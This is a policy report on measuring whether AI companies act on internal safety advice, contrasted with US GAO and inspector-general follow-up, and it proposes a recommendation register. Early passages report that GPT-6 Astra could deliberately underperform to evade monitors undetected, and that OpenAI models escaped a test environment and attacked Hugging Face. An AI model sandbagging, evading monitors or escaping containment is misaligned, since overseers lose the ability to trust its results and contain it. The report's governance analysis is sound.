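# Measuring whether internal AI safety recommendations change company decisions

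## Who gives safety advice inside AI companies, and who decides

Companies that build large AI models employ staff whose job includes testing models before launch, reporting what they find, and advising executives on whether to release a model, which safeguards to add and which working practices to fix. The executives then decide what to do. Measuring whether they act on the advice involves recording it, following it up, working out how much of it the company carries out, and testing whether it changed any decisions. Government auditors have done much of this for decades, but AI companies have so far published very little that would let outsiders measure how they respond to safety advice.

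OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 illustrates the difficulty. Astra was the company's first model at the level it labels "Critical" for cybersecurity, which means that with the right tools it can find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the launch, OpenAI concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It also said it had delayed parts of the model's development and release over several weeks while it strengthened those safeguards. In its *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, OpenAI acknowledged problems that remained unsolved. Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning, and when testers pushed it to evade the company's monitors, it could underperform on purpose without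 being detected.

Someone at OpenAI presumably reviewed that finding and advised the company on how to respond. Neither document includes the advice or the name of anyone who gave it or made the decision. The delay is decent evidence that safety work slowed the company down, but a reader cannot tell whether the safety staff asked for that delay, a longer one, or something else. Later that month, OpenAI held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, over concerns raised by its own researchers (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*), so in that case the source of the objection is public.

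In this report, a recommendation is a specific action that a safety, ethics or audit function advises a named decision-maker to take or not to take. General worries and test results without advice do not count. An internal safety function is any team, officer or committee inside an AI company whose job includes advising on the risks of its models or products. The management response is the decision-maker's recorded decision to accept a recommendation, accept it in part, or reject it with reasons. An override occurs when an identifiable person goes ahead against a recommendation. The uptake rate, which audit offices call the implementation rate, is the share of a defined set of recommendations that the company implements within a stated time.

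### Three questions inside the word "uptake"

Uptake of safety advice can mean that the decision-maker responded to it, that the company carried it out, or that the advice led the company to act differently than it otherwise would have.

Suppose OpenAI's safety staff had recommended keeping Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions from the general public at launch. (OpenAI did initially limit them to a small group of testers, but it has not said who proposed this.) A written reply from the chief executive would show that the staff got an answer, and a working restriction on launch day would show that the company carried out the advice. But the product team might already have planned the same restriction for its own reasons. The advice would then have changed nothing, yet the reply and the restriction would look the same as if the advice had led to the restriction.

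Replies, action and influence also require different evidence. A dated record shows whether anyone replied, but someone has to check the safeguard itself to find out whether the company acted. Influence is much harder to establish because it requires a comparison with what would have happened without the advice. An uptake rate measures only action. A safety team can score 100% without having any influence if it recommends only what the engineers already intend to do. A team whose advice executives usually reject will score low, even if it prevented one very bad launch.

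### OpenAI: a committee advises, the chief executive decides

OpenAI has published more detail than most AI companies about how safety advice reaches its decision-makers. The main document is its *Preparedness Framework*, a rulebook for risks of severe harm, whose latest version appears to be from April 2025. It assigns the advisory role to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company.

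Before a launch, staff generally run automated tests on the model and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group reads the report and judges whether the model has crossed a danger threshold. If it has, staff write a Safeguards Report, which lists how severe harm could occur, the protections against each possibility, and the remaining risk. The group can then recommend deployment, ask for more evaluation, or find the safeguards insufficient and recommend stronger ones or different launch conditions.

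All of this goes to "OpenAI Leadership", which means the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. That person makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk on the company's behalf. Leadership can also decide without the Safety Advisory Group's participation, since the group can only advise and has no power to "filibuster". Leadership appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms.

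The board of directors, which has a Safety and Security Committee, oversees the chief executive. The committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. The framework does not require the board to approve a launch beforehand, but OpenAI announced in September 2024 that the committee, together with the full board, could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. They can use this power only if the committee hears of the disagreement in time.

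Two details of the framework affect how uptake can be measured. First, OpenAI undertakes to document the reports that reach the Safety Advisory Group, along with the group's decision and reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary of its recommendation. But the framework does not require OpenAI to record how leadership responded to each recommendation. For major launches, OpenAI is to publish its reasoning for the deployment decision, with redactions where it thinks them necessary, but not the recommendation itself. Second, the framework tells the group to make its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing severe risk. This is sensible management, but it would also tend to raise the uptake rate, because executives find small requests easier to grant.

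In May 2026 OpenAI added a second rulebook, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its obligations under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Under the framework, OpenAI writes down why it considers a model's risks acceptable. Recommendations from the Safety Advisory Group and outside experts inform this justification "as available and appropriate", wording that allows OpenAI to write one without any recommendation. The board of OpenAI Ireland Limited oversees these risks for EU purposes. The framework refers to the older rulebook for the details of deployment decisions, so the chief executive still makes the final decision below board level.

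Some staff can directly stop the training and testing of models, but not launches. In July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the tighter monitoring that followed. When the system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity, without first having to make a recommendation to an executive.

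### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft

Under the policies in force in 2025, other large developers divided the work differently. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave the decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. The officer's duties included approving training and deployment decisions, which on paper comes close to a veto. Before proceeding, the two had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of Anthropic's directors, but the Trust had no vote on the launch.

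At Google DeepMind, when a model reached an early-warning threshold for a dangerous capability, an appropriate governance body had to approve the plan for dealing with it. The company gave its AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council as examples. Such a council can block a plan by withholding approval. Microsoft's arrangement looked more like OpenAI's. The executive officers in charge of its AI governance programme, or their delegates, received a recommendation on deployment and made the final decision. AI companies often rewrite these policies, so the details may have changed since.

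These differences affect which advice an uptake rate could count. At OpenAI and Microsoft, the adviser and the decision-maker are separate, so the decision can go against the recommendation. At Anthropic, an officer signs the decision jointly, and at Google DeepMind, a council must approve it, so neither can be overruled in the same sense. At these two companies, the advice worth counting would be what the testing teams told the officer or the council.

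### When the adviser moves or disappears

Following up a recommendation is easier when the team that made it still exists. OpenAI has repeatedly reorganised its safety teams. The Substack newsletter Obsolete reported in April 2025 that the company had disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI smarter than humans, in May 2024. In October 2024, OpenAI broke up the team of Miles Brundage, its senior adviser on readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI), and moved the staff into other departments. Çıtak (2026) reported in *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety* that the company disbanded its mission alignment team in February 2026.

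OpenAI's Preparedness team is the most relevant case, because giving advice was part of its formal job. In the original framework of December 2023, OpenAI had the team send regular reports to the Safety Advisory Group, with recommendations on what needed to change. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, a few weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. On 18 August a spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team", and the Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. Both sides accept that senior staff within existing teams now hold responsibility for separate subjects such as biological and cyber risk (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). According to OpenAI, they all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. OpenAI had described a similar division of the work among several teams in April 2025,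 so the summer's change may have been less abrupt than the headlines suggested.

Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, and Chloé Bakalar, its head of ethics for less than a year, among the departures.

None of this proves that OpenAI listens less to its safety staff. Specialists placed inside the teams that build safeguards may get more done than a separate unit writing reports. But it is harder to measure whether recommendations are followed when no one is clearly responsible for them. If the Preparedness team had recommended a new biological test in June 2026, someone would have had to take over that recommendation in August and check whether the company ever ran the test. Otherwise the recommendation would lapse without any executive having to reject it. A former employee described a similar problem to Obsolete: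 "I could never really tell what we had promised, if we had done it".

The rules also change, so a recommendation issued under one set of rules may be followed up under another. In April 2025 OpenAI expected to update its framework again before any of its models reached a Critical level. On 18 August 2026 the company was rewriting it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Astra went on sale at the Critical level sixteen days later. At the end of September the company was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

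### The case for an internal audit function

One remedy would be to assign the follow-up to people who do not work for the executives receiving the advice. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) proposes such a team. In corporate governance, an internal audit team evaluates whether a company's risk management, controls and governance are adequate and effective. It is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board.

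Schuett bases the argument on the Three Lines Model, which is common among listed companies, especially in finance. Product teams manage the risks of their own work, specialist teams support and challenge them, and internal audit checks the whole arrangement for the board. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is one of the specialist teams in this model. An internal auditor would examine both the group and the leadership, and could tell the board which recommendations remained open without going through the executive who had rejected them. Schuett expects that auditors could also identify risk practices that do not work, give directors a more accurate picture of current risk, and act as a contact point for whistleblowers.

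The supporting evidence comes from other industries, where studies that Schuett cites associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention. This is weak evidence, because well-run firms may be more likely to pay for good auditors, and Schuett knew of no earlier study of how well internal audit would work at frontier AI developers. Schuett also acknowledges that audits add friction, that senior management can capture the auditors, and that the benefit depends on whether particular individuals can recognise a bad practice.

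In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) distinguish audits of the model, of the technical systems around it, and of governance, which includes release gates, escalation routes and controls on overrides. Model audits are expensive, can delay a release, and go out of date quickly as people find new ways around the model's safeguards. Governance audits cost little, are unlikely to delay a release, and go out of date slowly. Tracking recommendations is governance work, so by this analysis it belongs to the cheapest and least disruptive kind of audit.

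Timing the audits is harder. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so an annual audit would come after about three launches. That may be soon enough for standing recommendations, which concern lasting practices and systems. It is far too late for release recommendations, which concern one particular launch and lose most of their value once it has happened. Quarterly or continuous audits would help, but would create more friction for the development and safety teams.

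The other trade-off concerns access to sensitive information. Auditors who can see evaluations, logs and code give better assurance, but each additional person with access makes a leak more likely. An in-house audit reduces that risk but raises more doubts about independence than an outside audit would. Gomez and colleagues suggest tiers of access, secure reading rooms, and permissions that expire. The problem is smaller when measuring uptake, because an auditor needs only paperwork to see whether an executive answered a recommendation. The auditor needs the technical material mainly to confirm that a promised safeguard works.

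Capture looks like the more serious obstacle, because managers embarrassed by a low uptake rate might pressure the auditor. The EU code of practice does not remove this risk. It requires signatories to make someone responsible for assessing whether their risk processes are adequate, and to have the results reported to the board or an equivalent body, but it lets them choose who does the assessment.

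### No published uptake rate

As of 5 December 2026, no AI company is known to have published an uptake rate for its internal safety recommendations. OpenAI's two frameworks, its August statement on pacing and its two Astra statements contain no count of recommendations made, accepted or rejected. The absence of published figures doesn't show whether executives follow nearly all the advice they get or ignore most of it.

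In the US government, such tracking is routine. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, and the inspectors general, who oversee individual agencies from within, track their recommendations for years and publish which ones remain open.

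## How GAO and inspectors general follow up their recommendations

The law requires agencies to respond in writing to recommendations from GAO and inspectors general, who check the responses and publish the results. Neither GAO nor the inspectors general can compel an agency to act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *GAO and Inspector General Recommendations to Agencies* (2026). In October 2026 GAO listed over 5,000 open recommendations, meaning those that were still valid but that agencies had not fully carried out. Inspectors general were tracking over 12,000 more.

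### From draft to closure at the FBI

One recommendation to the FBI illustrates the whole process. GAO's *FBI Face Recognition Technology* (2016) reviewed the bureau's face recognition system, which police could use to search about 30 million photos. An officer submits a picture of an unknown person and chooses how many possible matches to receive, from 2 to 50. GAO found that the FBI had tested the system only for lists of 50, using a database of 926,000 photos. When the person was in the database, the list included them 86% of the time, just above the required 85%. The FBI had not measured how often the system matched people wrongly. It had originally set a requirement of 20% for this false positive rate but later decided that the requirement was irrelevant.

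GAO recommended that the Director of the FBI test the system for every list size and identify its detection and false positive rates. Before publishing a report, GAO sends the agency a draft. Under its agency protocols (GAO, 2019), it generally allows 7 to 30 days for comments and asks for a single position from the whole agency, with reasons for any disagreement. The Justice Department, which oversees the FBI, rejected the recommendation, arguing that the system could not produce false positives because it only gave investigators leads and did not positively identify anyone.

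GAO disagreed with the Justice Department and kept the recommendation. It printed the department's letter and its own reply in the same report, so readers could compare the arguments. Of the report's six recommendations, Justice accepted one, accepted two in part and rejected three. GAO clarified one recommendation and updated another in response to the comments.

Once GAO publishes a report, it enters the recommendations in a public database. The audited agency then has 180 days to send GAO and several congressional committees a written statement of what it has done or plans to do. GAO staff contact the agency at least once a year to ask about progress, according to Mixon's *Implementing GAO Recommendations and Audit Follow-up*. Under the protocols, they also obtain supporting documents and do enough work to verify that the agency is taking the recommended action.

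GAO also reported on the FBI's progress at congressional hearings. In March 2017, the Justice Department and the FBI still disagreed with three of the six recommendations and had fully implemented none (GAO, *Face Recognition Technology*, 2017). GAO included the recommendations in a letter to the department in April 2019. That June, Goodwin told a House committee that the FBI had fully implemented one recommendation and that there had been no action on three others, including the accuracy tests (Goodwin, *Face Recognition Technology*, 2019).

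However, the FBI had already commissioned the tests. The online entry for GAO's *FACE Recognition Technology* (2016) shows that a federally funded research centre assessed the system in 2017 and reported that December that it met the required detection rate for every list size from 2 to 50. In annual follow-up, an auditor cannot credit an agency for work it does not know about, and here the public record appears to have lagged about eighteen months behind the work because the FBI did not give GAO this information until June 2019.

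GAO then marked the recommendation "Closed – Implemented", although the FBI had not done everything GAO asked. In the status text, GAO acknowledged that the centre "did not specifically assess" how often the system produced false matches. GAO noted that the centre had described how the size of the database would affect false positives, and that FBI specialists reviewed all images the system returned. It concluded that the FBI had "better assurance" that the system gave useful leads.

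GAO's protocols allow this, because GAO can close a recommendation when the agency's action "in substance meets the intent". But the missing false positive rate was what Justice had refused to accept in 2016. Someone who counted only the labels would record a complete success, although the status text shows a partial one.

GAO eventually closed all six recommendations as implemented, including the three that Justice had rejected. In one of those three, GAO asked the department to find out why it had not published privacy assessments on time and to fix the process. Justice replied that it would review the process as part of its general commitment to improvement, not in response to GAO. It later introduced a faster procedure and approved 19 FBI assessments in about a year, up from five in the previous twelve months. GAO's influence on this well-documented improvement is unclear, because the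 department had said it would review the process anyway.

An agency's first response therefore may not predict what it will do. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (February 2024) made eight recommendations to the Department of Homeland Security. Seven concerned an AI tool for detecting personal information, and the eighth was to check the accuracy of the department's inventory of AI systems. The department agreed to all eight and had produced the necessary documents by January 2025. GAO closed each recommendation and noted the evidence, such as a monitoring plan or a set of testing procedures.

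The same department also agreed to the single recommendation in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a December report on the risks of AI to critical infrastructure. GAO asked the department to update its guidance "expeditiously", but in February 2026 the recommendation was still open, with an estimated completion date of 31 March 2027. The department said a presidential order had paused the wider policy while the government reviewed it. If a register had recorded only acceptances, the department would have received full credit in 2024.

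### Priority recommendations and letters to agency heads

GAO classifies about 450 of its open recommendations as priorities because they could significantly improve government operations, for example by saving large sums, eliminating fraud or reducing a serious risk. Since 2015 it has sent annual letters about them to the heads of selected departments and agencies. The letters are no more binding than the original reports, but they make it harder for a department head to claim not to have been told.

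GAO's letter to Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin on 20 July 2026, *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), is typical. The department had 507 open recommendations in public reports, 39 of them priorities. GAO selected three areas for Mullin's personal attention: disaster response, cybersecurity, and immigration and border security. One recommendation concerned Immigration and Customs Enforcement, whose public figures understated the number of people it had detained by tens of thousands. GAO sent copies of the letter to the relevant congressional committees and published it online.

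The previous letter, from May 2025, also listed 39 priorities. Between the two letters, the department implemented five, and GAO closed two that were no longer valid and added seven new ones. A board that saw only the two totals would miss these changes, so it would need separate figures for recommendations added, implemented and dropped.

GAO also writes to officials below the head of a department. *Chief Information Officer Open Recommendations* (2026), addressed to the Department of Veterans Affairs, lists 38 open recommendations within the chief information officer's area of responsibility, four of them priorities. Writing to these officials reduces the risk that a technical recommendation stays open because it reached someone too senior to work on it.

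The effect of the letters alone is hard to determine. The FBI supplied its test results about two months after GAO's April 2019 letter, but the House hearing also took place during that time.

### How inspectors general follow up

Inspectors general use a similar process, but the agency's own officials have more control over it. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set the basic rules in its Circular A-50 of 1982. Management has up to six months after a final audit report to decide how to respond to each recommendation. A Department of Commerce order that applies the circular defines "resolution" as the point at which management agrees on what action to take. If managers and auditors cannot agree, a senior agency official responsible for audit follow-up decides.

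That answer, known as the management decision or final decision, can be that no action is necessary. The next stage is final action, which the Department of Justice's *The Attorney General's Semiannual Management Report to Congress* (2026) defines as completing everything that management decided was necessary. A manager who thinks a small change is enough can therefore reach final action by making only that change, even if the inspector general asked for more. The report partly addresses this problem by using the inspector general's records to show which recommendations remain open.

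Inspectors general and agency management both report to Congress twice a year. The inspector general must give a report to the head of the agency by 30 April and 31 October. Under the Inspector General Act (5 U.S.C. 405), the report must identify each significant recommendation for which the agency has not completed corrective action. The agency head cannot edit the report, but must send it to Congress within 30 days, along with a separate report from management, and make it public within another 60 days. Congress can therefore compare two accounts of the same audits.

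On 28 May, the Justice Department issued its management report for the six months to 31 March 2026. It lists audits more than a year old for which management had made its decisions but not completed final action. A few of them follow.

| Subject of the audit | Date of audit report | Recommendations | Completed |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Tribal justice infrastructure programme | January 2017 | 12 | 11 |
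| How the FBI notifies victims of cybercrime | March 2019 | 13 | 11 |
| Maintenance and construction of federal prisons | May 2023 | 2 | 0 |
| FBI programme on violent serial crime | July 2024 | 3 | 0 |
| How the FBI handles tips about sexual offences against children | August 2024 | 11 | 6 |

The counts are more informative than the comments beside them. On the violent crime programme, the Justice Department wrote that the FBI had "completed various actions", but the inspector general had closed none of the three recommendations. The department planned to finish the work for nearly every audit, including the one from 2017, in fiscal year 2026.

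Justice also reported that policy and management changes had led to the closure of 50 recommendations from these older audits during the six months. This shows that old recommendations can still be resolved, but calculating an uptake rate would also require knowing how many were open at the start.

A joint council of the inspectors general collects recommendations from across the government on a public website, Oversight.gov. Users can sort the open recommendations by agency, age and other measures, so a member of Congress can compare departments without reading dozens of separate reports.

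### Reporting with the budget request

The Good Accounting Obligation in Government Act of 2019 (GAO-IG Act) requires agencies to report on open recommendations when they ask Congress for money. For each public recommendation more than a year old, the agency must give the status, along with a timeline if it intends to act or a detailed justification if it has decided not to. It must also explain any discrepancy between its own list and the auditors' lists. The act does not require agencies to implement the recommendations.

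In July 2015 GAO recommended that the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) give drug distributors more guidance on monitoring and reporting suspicious orders. More than ten years later, in its *Annual Report to Congress on Outstanding GAO and OIG Recommendations* (2026), dated 23 March, the Department of Justice wrote that the DEA "plans to fully implement this recommendation in FY 2026". The department gave the same answer for dozens of other recommendations, changing only the name of the agency.

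In one refusal described in the report, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives rejected GAO's recommendation that it find a way to share combined data on guns recovered in Mexico with investigators at Homeland Security. The bureau said it had already documented good-faith efforts to share such data routinely, and asked GAO to close the recommendation. An agency that refuses a recommendation cannot remove it from GAO's records, and this one remained on the open list with the bureau's reasons beside it.

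The identical promises are less useful, but anyone can still check whether the department kept them. Fiscal year 2026 ended on 30 September, so the department's next annual report can be used to see which recommendations it finished on time.

Agencies were slow to comply with the act. *Disclosing Oversight Recommendations*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), examined the budget documents of 19 major agencies for fiscal years 2020 to 2022. By fiscal year 2022, only four agencies met all the reporting requirements, ten met some and five met none. Justice was one of the four, so an agency can meet the requirements without telling Congress very much. The Department of Health and Human Services published 672 pages and still did not meet them all. It counted 454 open recommendations, while its inspector general counted 486, and it explained the difference in general terms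 without listing the missing recommendations.

GAO found better results two budget cycles later. Of the 24 large agencies it checked, 20 had listed their open recommendations and described their status (*Audit Recommendations*, 2023). Sixteen of those 20 had also followed the submission rules, such as publishing the report on time and sending copies to the auditors. These figures are not directly comparable with POGO's, because GAO examined fewer of the required elements and more agencies. But some agencies had clearly improved. POGO had placed the Departments of Defense and Labor among the five agencies that met none of the requirements, and GAO cited both as good examples because they published spreadsheets that readers could sort and filter.

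Some agencies told GAO that the requirements were confusing, and some had too few staff or inadequate technology. Agencies also interpreted the act differently. One left out every recommendation issued after January 2021, while another included some from January 2023. Several gave the status as "open" or "in progress". The agencies that coped better had a tracking system, written instructions for staff, or regular contact with the auditors. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the inspector general sent management a monthly list of open recommendations and due dates, which helped catch errors before the annual report.

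GAO made two recommendations to OMB as a result. The online entry for GAO's *Audit Recommendations* (2023) shows that GAO closed the first after OMB clarified the reporting requirements in July 2024. The second asked OMB to tell agencies to consider adopting the good practices. OMB replied that these were only suggestions. It had given GAO no update by April 2026, so the second recommendation remained open.

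### Why agencies act without being forced

Agencies are free to reject GAO's recommendations but implement roughly three-quarters of them. GAO (2014) attributes this rate to the quality of its evidence. Auditors must establish what should be happening, what is happening, why the two differ, and what harm results. In the FBI case, the bureau's own rules required it to test a system against all its users' needs, but it had tested the system with only one list size. Officials thought false positives did not matter for investigative leads, but GAO warned that such errors could waste police time and bring innocent people under suspicion.

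Justice had all of this evidence in 2016 and still dismissed the recommendation, though careful evidence makes that harder to do. GAO needed ways to keep pressing the issue, and several of them depend on others.

GAO has a legal right to a wide range of agency records and can go to court to enforce it. Without this right, an agency could avoid an unwelcome recommendation by withholding the evidence for it, or claim to have acted on a recommendation without proving it.

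Publication also matters because journalists, campaigners and members of Congress can use what GAO publishes. But the public database omits recommendations that an agency considers classified or sensitive. GAO gives those reports to people with the right clearance or a need to know.

Congress provides most of the pressure. It can hold hearings, ask for regular updates during the budget process, withhold funds, or write a recommendation into law, in which case the agency can no longer decline it. In 2025, for example, Congress passed a law requiring the Office of Personnel Management to verify which family members were eligible for federal employees' health insurance. GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) lists this among the provisions its work contributed to.

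This follow-up works only if the auditor can annoy the agency without putting itself at risk. The departments that GAO audits do not appoint its head or set its budget. Inspectors general are required by law to report to Congress, but they are part of the executive branch, and the president can dismiss them.

The Mercatus Center's *Implementing Solutions* criticises agencies for slow action, opaque data and lax accountability. The Justice Department's open recommendations from 2015 and 2017 give this criticism some support. Publication and congressional attention make neglect visible, but Congress has to be interested enough to act.

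### The weakening of inspectors general

President Trump has fired 11 of the 13 inspectors general in Cabinet departments during his second term, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* (2026). The Partnership, a nonprofit that studies the federal workforce, found that the average Cabinet inspector general's office had 19% fewer staff in May 2026 than in December 2024. In the first half of fiscal year 2026, these offices issued on average 15% fewer audit reports and 25% fewer investigative reports than in 2020 to 2024.

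The largest staff cuts were at the Treasury, Education, and Housing and Urban Development, which also had the steepest falls in investigative reports, between 54% and 59%. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the cuts reduced the work. Counting reports also gives a review of one building the same weight as a review of a whole department, but the Partnership saw little reason to think that the offices had switched to fewer, larger investigations.

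Semiannual reports for the second half of fiscal year 2025 also took longer to become public, averaging 106 days, twice as long as in 2020 to 2024. A 43-day government shutdown probably explains part of the delay, and the average returned to normal for the next set of reports. But the Homeland Security inspector general's report for the period ending in September 2025 took nine months to appear, about five months longer than the law allows, and the following one had still not appeared by mid-August 2026.

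GAO, which works for Congress, avoided a comparable cut, at least at first. It had the equivalent of 3,556 full-time staff in fiscal year 2025, down from 3,576 the year before. The periods differ, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the view that an auditor is safer outside the branch of government it audits.

Weaker auditors can also make an agency's record look better. If an inspector general completes fewer audits, the agency receives fewer new recommendations, and its list of open ones can shrink even if it fixes no more problems than before. Anyone tracking uptake over time therefore needs to know how many recommendations the auditors issued and how many staff they had.

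### Which of these supports AI companies lack

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is in a weaker position than either kind of government auditor, because the executives it advises also choose its members. No law requires the chief executive to answer the group's recommendations within 180 days, or at all. The group's members presumably see far more of OpenAI's work than an outsider would, but they depend on the company's permission and have nothing like GAO's right to go to court for records.

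Some of the group's recommendations probably include details that would help an attacker, which is a good reason not to publish them in full. GAO handles this by separating sensitive recommendations from the rest, and a company could do the same. It could publish the number, age and status of the recommendations without describing any vulnerabilities.

The board of directors is the nearest equivalent to Congress, and it is stronger in one respect because it can reverse a launch decision directly, whereas GAO has to persuade an agency or wait for Congress. But Congress hears from auditors the agencies do not employ, and the public can read most of what it receives. OpenAI's board relies heavily on what the company tells it, unless it has something like the independent audit team that Schuett proposes.

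A company could copy much of the government's routine by requiring a written answer with reasons to each recommendation, keeping the recommendation open until someone other than the responsible manager has checked the work, and listing old open recommendations for the board twice a year. But it cannot give itself an outside body with a legal right to its records and some control over its money.

The government's deadlines would also need to change for recommendations about a model's release, which a company would have to answer before the launch. Major AI models come out more often than every six months, so a company with 180 days to reply could launch its next model before it had to answer the advice about the current one. Six months is reasonable for a standing recommendation, such as one about how staff report incidents.

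## Recording recommendations and the company's answers

A company that wants to know how often it follows safety advice needs a register, a single list of each recommendation and the company's answer. GAO publishes its recommendations in formal reports, so it is clear what it has recommended. Inside an AI company, advice may come in a test report, a chat message or a remark at the end of a meeting, and people can disagree in good faith about whether it was a recommendation.

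Keeping such a list may also make the company more likely to adopt the advice. Kwamena Aikins (2012), in *Determinants of auditee adoption of audit recommendations*, surveyed local government audit executives and found that managers' adoption of recommendations was linked to whether auditors documented and tracked the recommendations and later verified the work. These are the auditors' own accounts, and an office that tracks its advice carefully probably does other things well too, which could also explain the link.

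### What counts as a recommendation

The company should settle the rules before anyone makes the first entry. Afterwards, everyone will know which interpretation improves their own score.

Written advice counts as a recommendation when it proposes a specific action to someone who can take it, whether or not the author uses the word "recommend". Each action gets its own entry in the register. If a test report recommends a stronger filter, a second round of tests and a smaller launch, the register gains three entries. With a single entry, an executive could approve the filter, refuse the rest and describe the report as accepted. Advice that a launch can go ahead also belongs in the register, but it is labelled separately because product teams rarely object to it.

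Advice given in a meeting or chat counts as a recommendation once the adviser enters it in the register, which should happen by the end of the next working day. The decision-maker gets a copy and can dispute the wording but cannot delete the entry. Spoken advice counts so that an executive can't keep the register short by asking people to phone instead of writing, and it must be confirmed in writing so that the two sides don't have to argue from memory.

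The adviser should record a recommendation even if the executive agrees to it immediately. Mixon explains that GAO's auditors talk to agencies throughout an audit, so an agency can fix a problem without waiting for the report. Such quick fixes are good practice, but a company that didn't record them would undercount its safety team's successes.

A warning that doesn't request an action doesn't count as a recommendation. An executive can't accept or reject "I'm worried about how this model behaves in long conversations," and an auditor can't check whether the company followed it. Such warnings should go on a separate list of concerns. The safety team should either turn each concern into a recommendation or note why it needs no action, within five working days or before the launch, whichever comes first. Without this list, an adviser under pressure could avoid a confrontation by staying vague,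 and the warning would go unrecorded.

A request for more testing time counts as a recommendation if it explains what the time is for and goes to someone who can change the launch date. "Launch on 17 March instead of 10 March so that we can finish the biology tests" proposes a specific delay, which an executive can grant, refuse or shorten from seven days to three. A tester's request to a colleague for another day on a shared machine does not count, because it only concerns scheduling. When staff ask for "more time" without giving a purpose, whoever keeps the register should ask for one, but should enter the request even without it if the launch is close. Disagreements before a launch are often about time, so leaving out these requests would remove some of the most useful evidence. If such a request were recorded, OpenAI's board could compare the several weeks' delay before GPT-6 Astra with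 the delay its safety staff had wanted.

If a team repeats a recommendation, the original entry keeps its date and gets a note, so that reminders are not counted as new recommendations. If the team withdraws a recommendation, the entry stays, with the reason for the withdrawal.

### Days for a launch, months for a practice

The register should separate release recommendations from standing ones. A recommendation is standing if the action would keep most of its value when taken a month after the launch, as rewriting the procedure for reporting incidents would. Otherwise it is a release recommendation, such as holding back a model until a filter works. Advice to test a filter before launch and every three months afterwards needs one entry of each kind.

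If a safety team found a fault ten days before a launch and followed GAO's timetable, the company could launch the model before the comment period on the draft ended, and months before a written answer was due.

Shorter deadlines alone would not solve the problem, because the government's procedure is designed for recommendations that will still be worth carrying out when the answer arrives. The Drug Enforcement Administration could still help drug distributors by issuing guidance ten years late. An AI company can withdraw a model after launch, but it cannot undo what people have already done with it. Auditors also close recommendations that are no longer valid, as GAO did with two of its priority recommendations to Homeland Security. If an AI company copied that rule, an executive could remove unwelcome advice from the list of open recommendations by launching the model.

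A recommendation about a model release needs an answer before the launch. A company could require a written answer within two working days, and always before anyone authorises the release. If the model launches without an answer, the register should record that the person who authorised the release overrode the recommendation, so that ignoring a recommendation is no easier than rejecting it. The deadline for carrying out the recommendation should be tied to an event, such as "before general release", because launch dates change.

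Thirty days is enough time for the company to decide how to answer a standing recommendation. Carrying it out may then take months, so the answer should include a completion date.

Government auditors may issue interim reports on urgent problems so that officials can act before the final report appears. For AI companies, Gomez and colleagues list rapid, one-off reviews among the alternatives to an annual cycle. Either an interim report or a rapid review would suit a recommendation about a release better than the normal follow-up.

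If the safety team asks for restrictions on a model after its launch, that request is a new recommendation and needs its own entry. If the company then takes this weaker measure, it should not mark the earlier recommendation as implemented.

### What each entry contains

Auditors have already worked out much of what makes a recommendation actionable. GAO's *Government Auditing Standards* (2024), known as the Yellow Book, sets the rules for audits of US government programmes. Its chapter on reports, *Report Content*, states that a recommendation is effective when auditors address it to someone with the authority to act and when the action is specific, feasible, cost-effective and measurable. The recommendation should also follow from the findings and deal with the cause of the problem.

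The Institute of Internal Auditors, the professional body for auditors who work inside organisations, introduced new standards in the same year. Its *Conformance Readiness Assessment* (2024) explains that the final audit report must now name the people responsible for addressing the findings and give a planned completion date. If managers began fixing a problem before the report came out, the auditors must acknowledge that work.

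"Do not release the model until the filter reads whole conversations" could pass these tests if it went to someone who controlled the release, whereas "Improve biosecurity" would fail nearly all of them. The requirement that advice be cost-effective should be applied carefully at an AI company, because a safety team may estimate the cost of a week's delay poorly. Advisers should not drop a request because they expect an executive to find it expensive. The executive can cite the cost when refusing, and the board can then judge whether that was a good reason.

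Most of the fields follow from these standards:

- **Issuer:** a person as well as a team, because the company may later dissolve the team.
- **Addressee:** someone with the power to take the action.
- **Action asked for:** one action, in words that an outsider could understand.
- **Risk addressed:** the harm that could occur and the test result or other evidence behind the concern.
- **Severity:** the issuer's rating. An executive who disagrees can add a second rating but cannot replace the first.
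- **Deadline:** one date for the answer and another date or event for the action.
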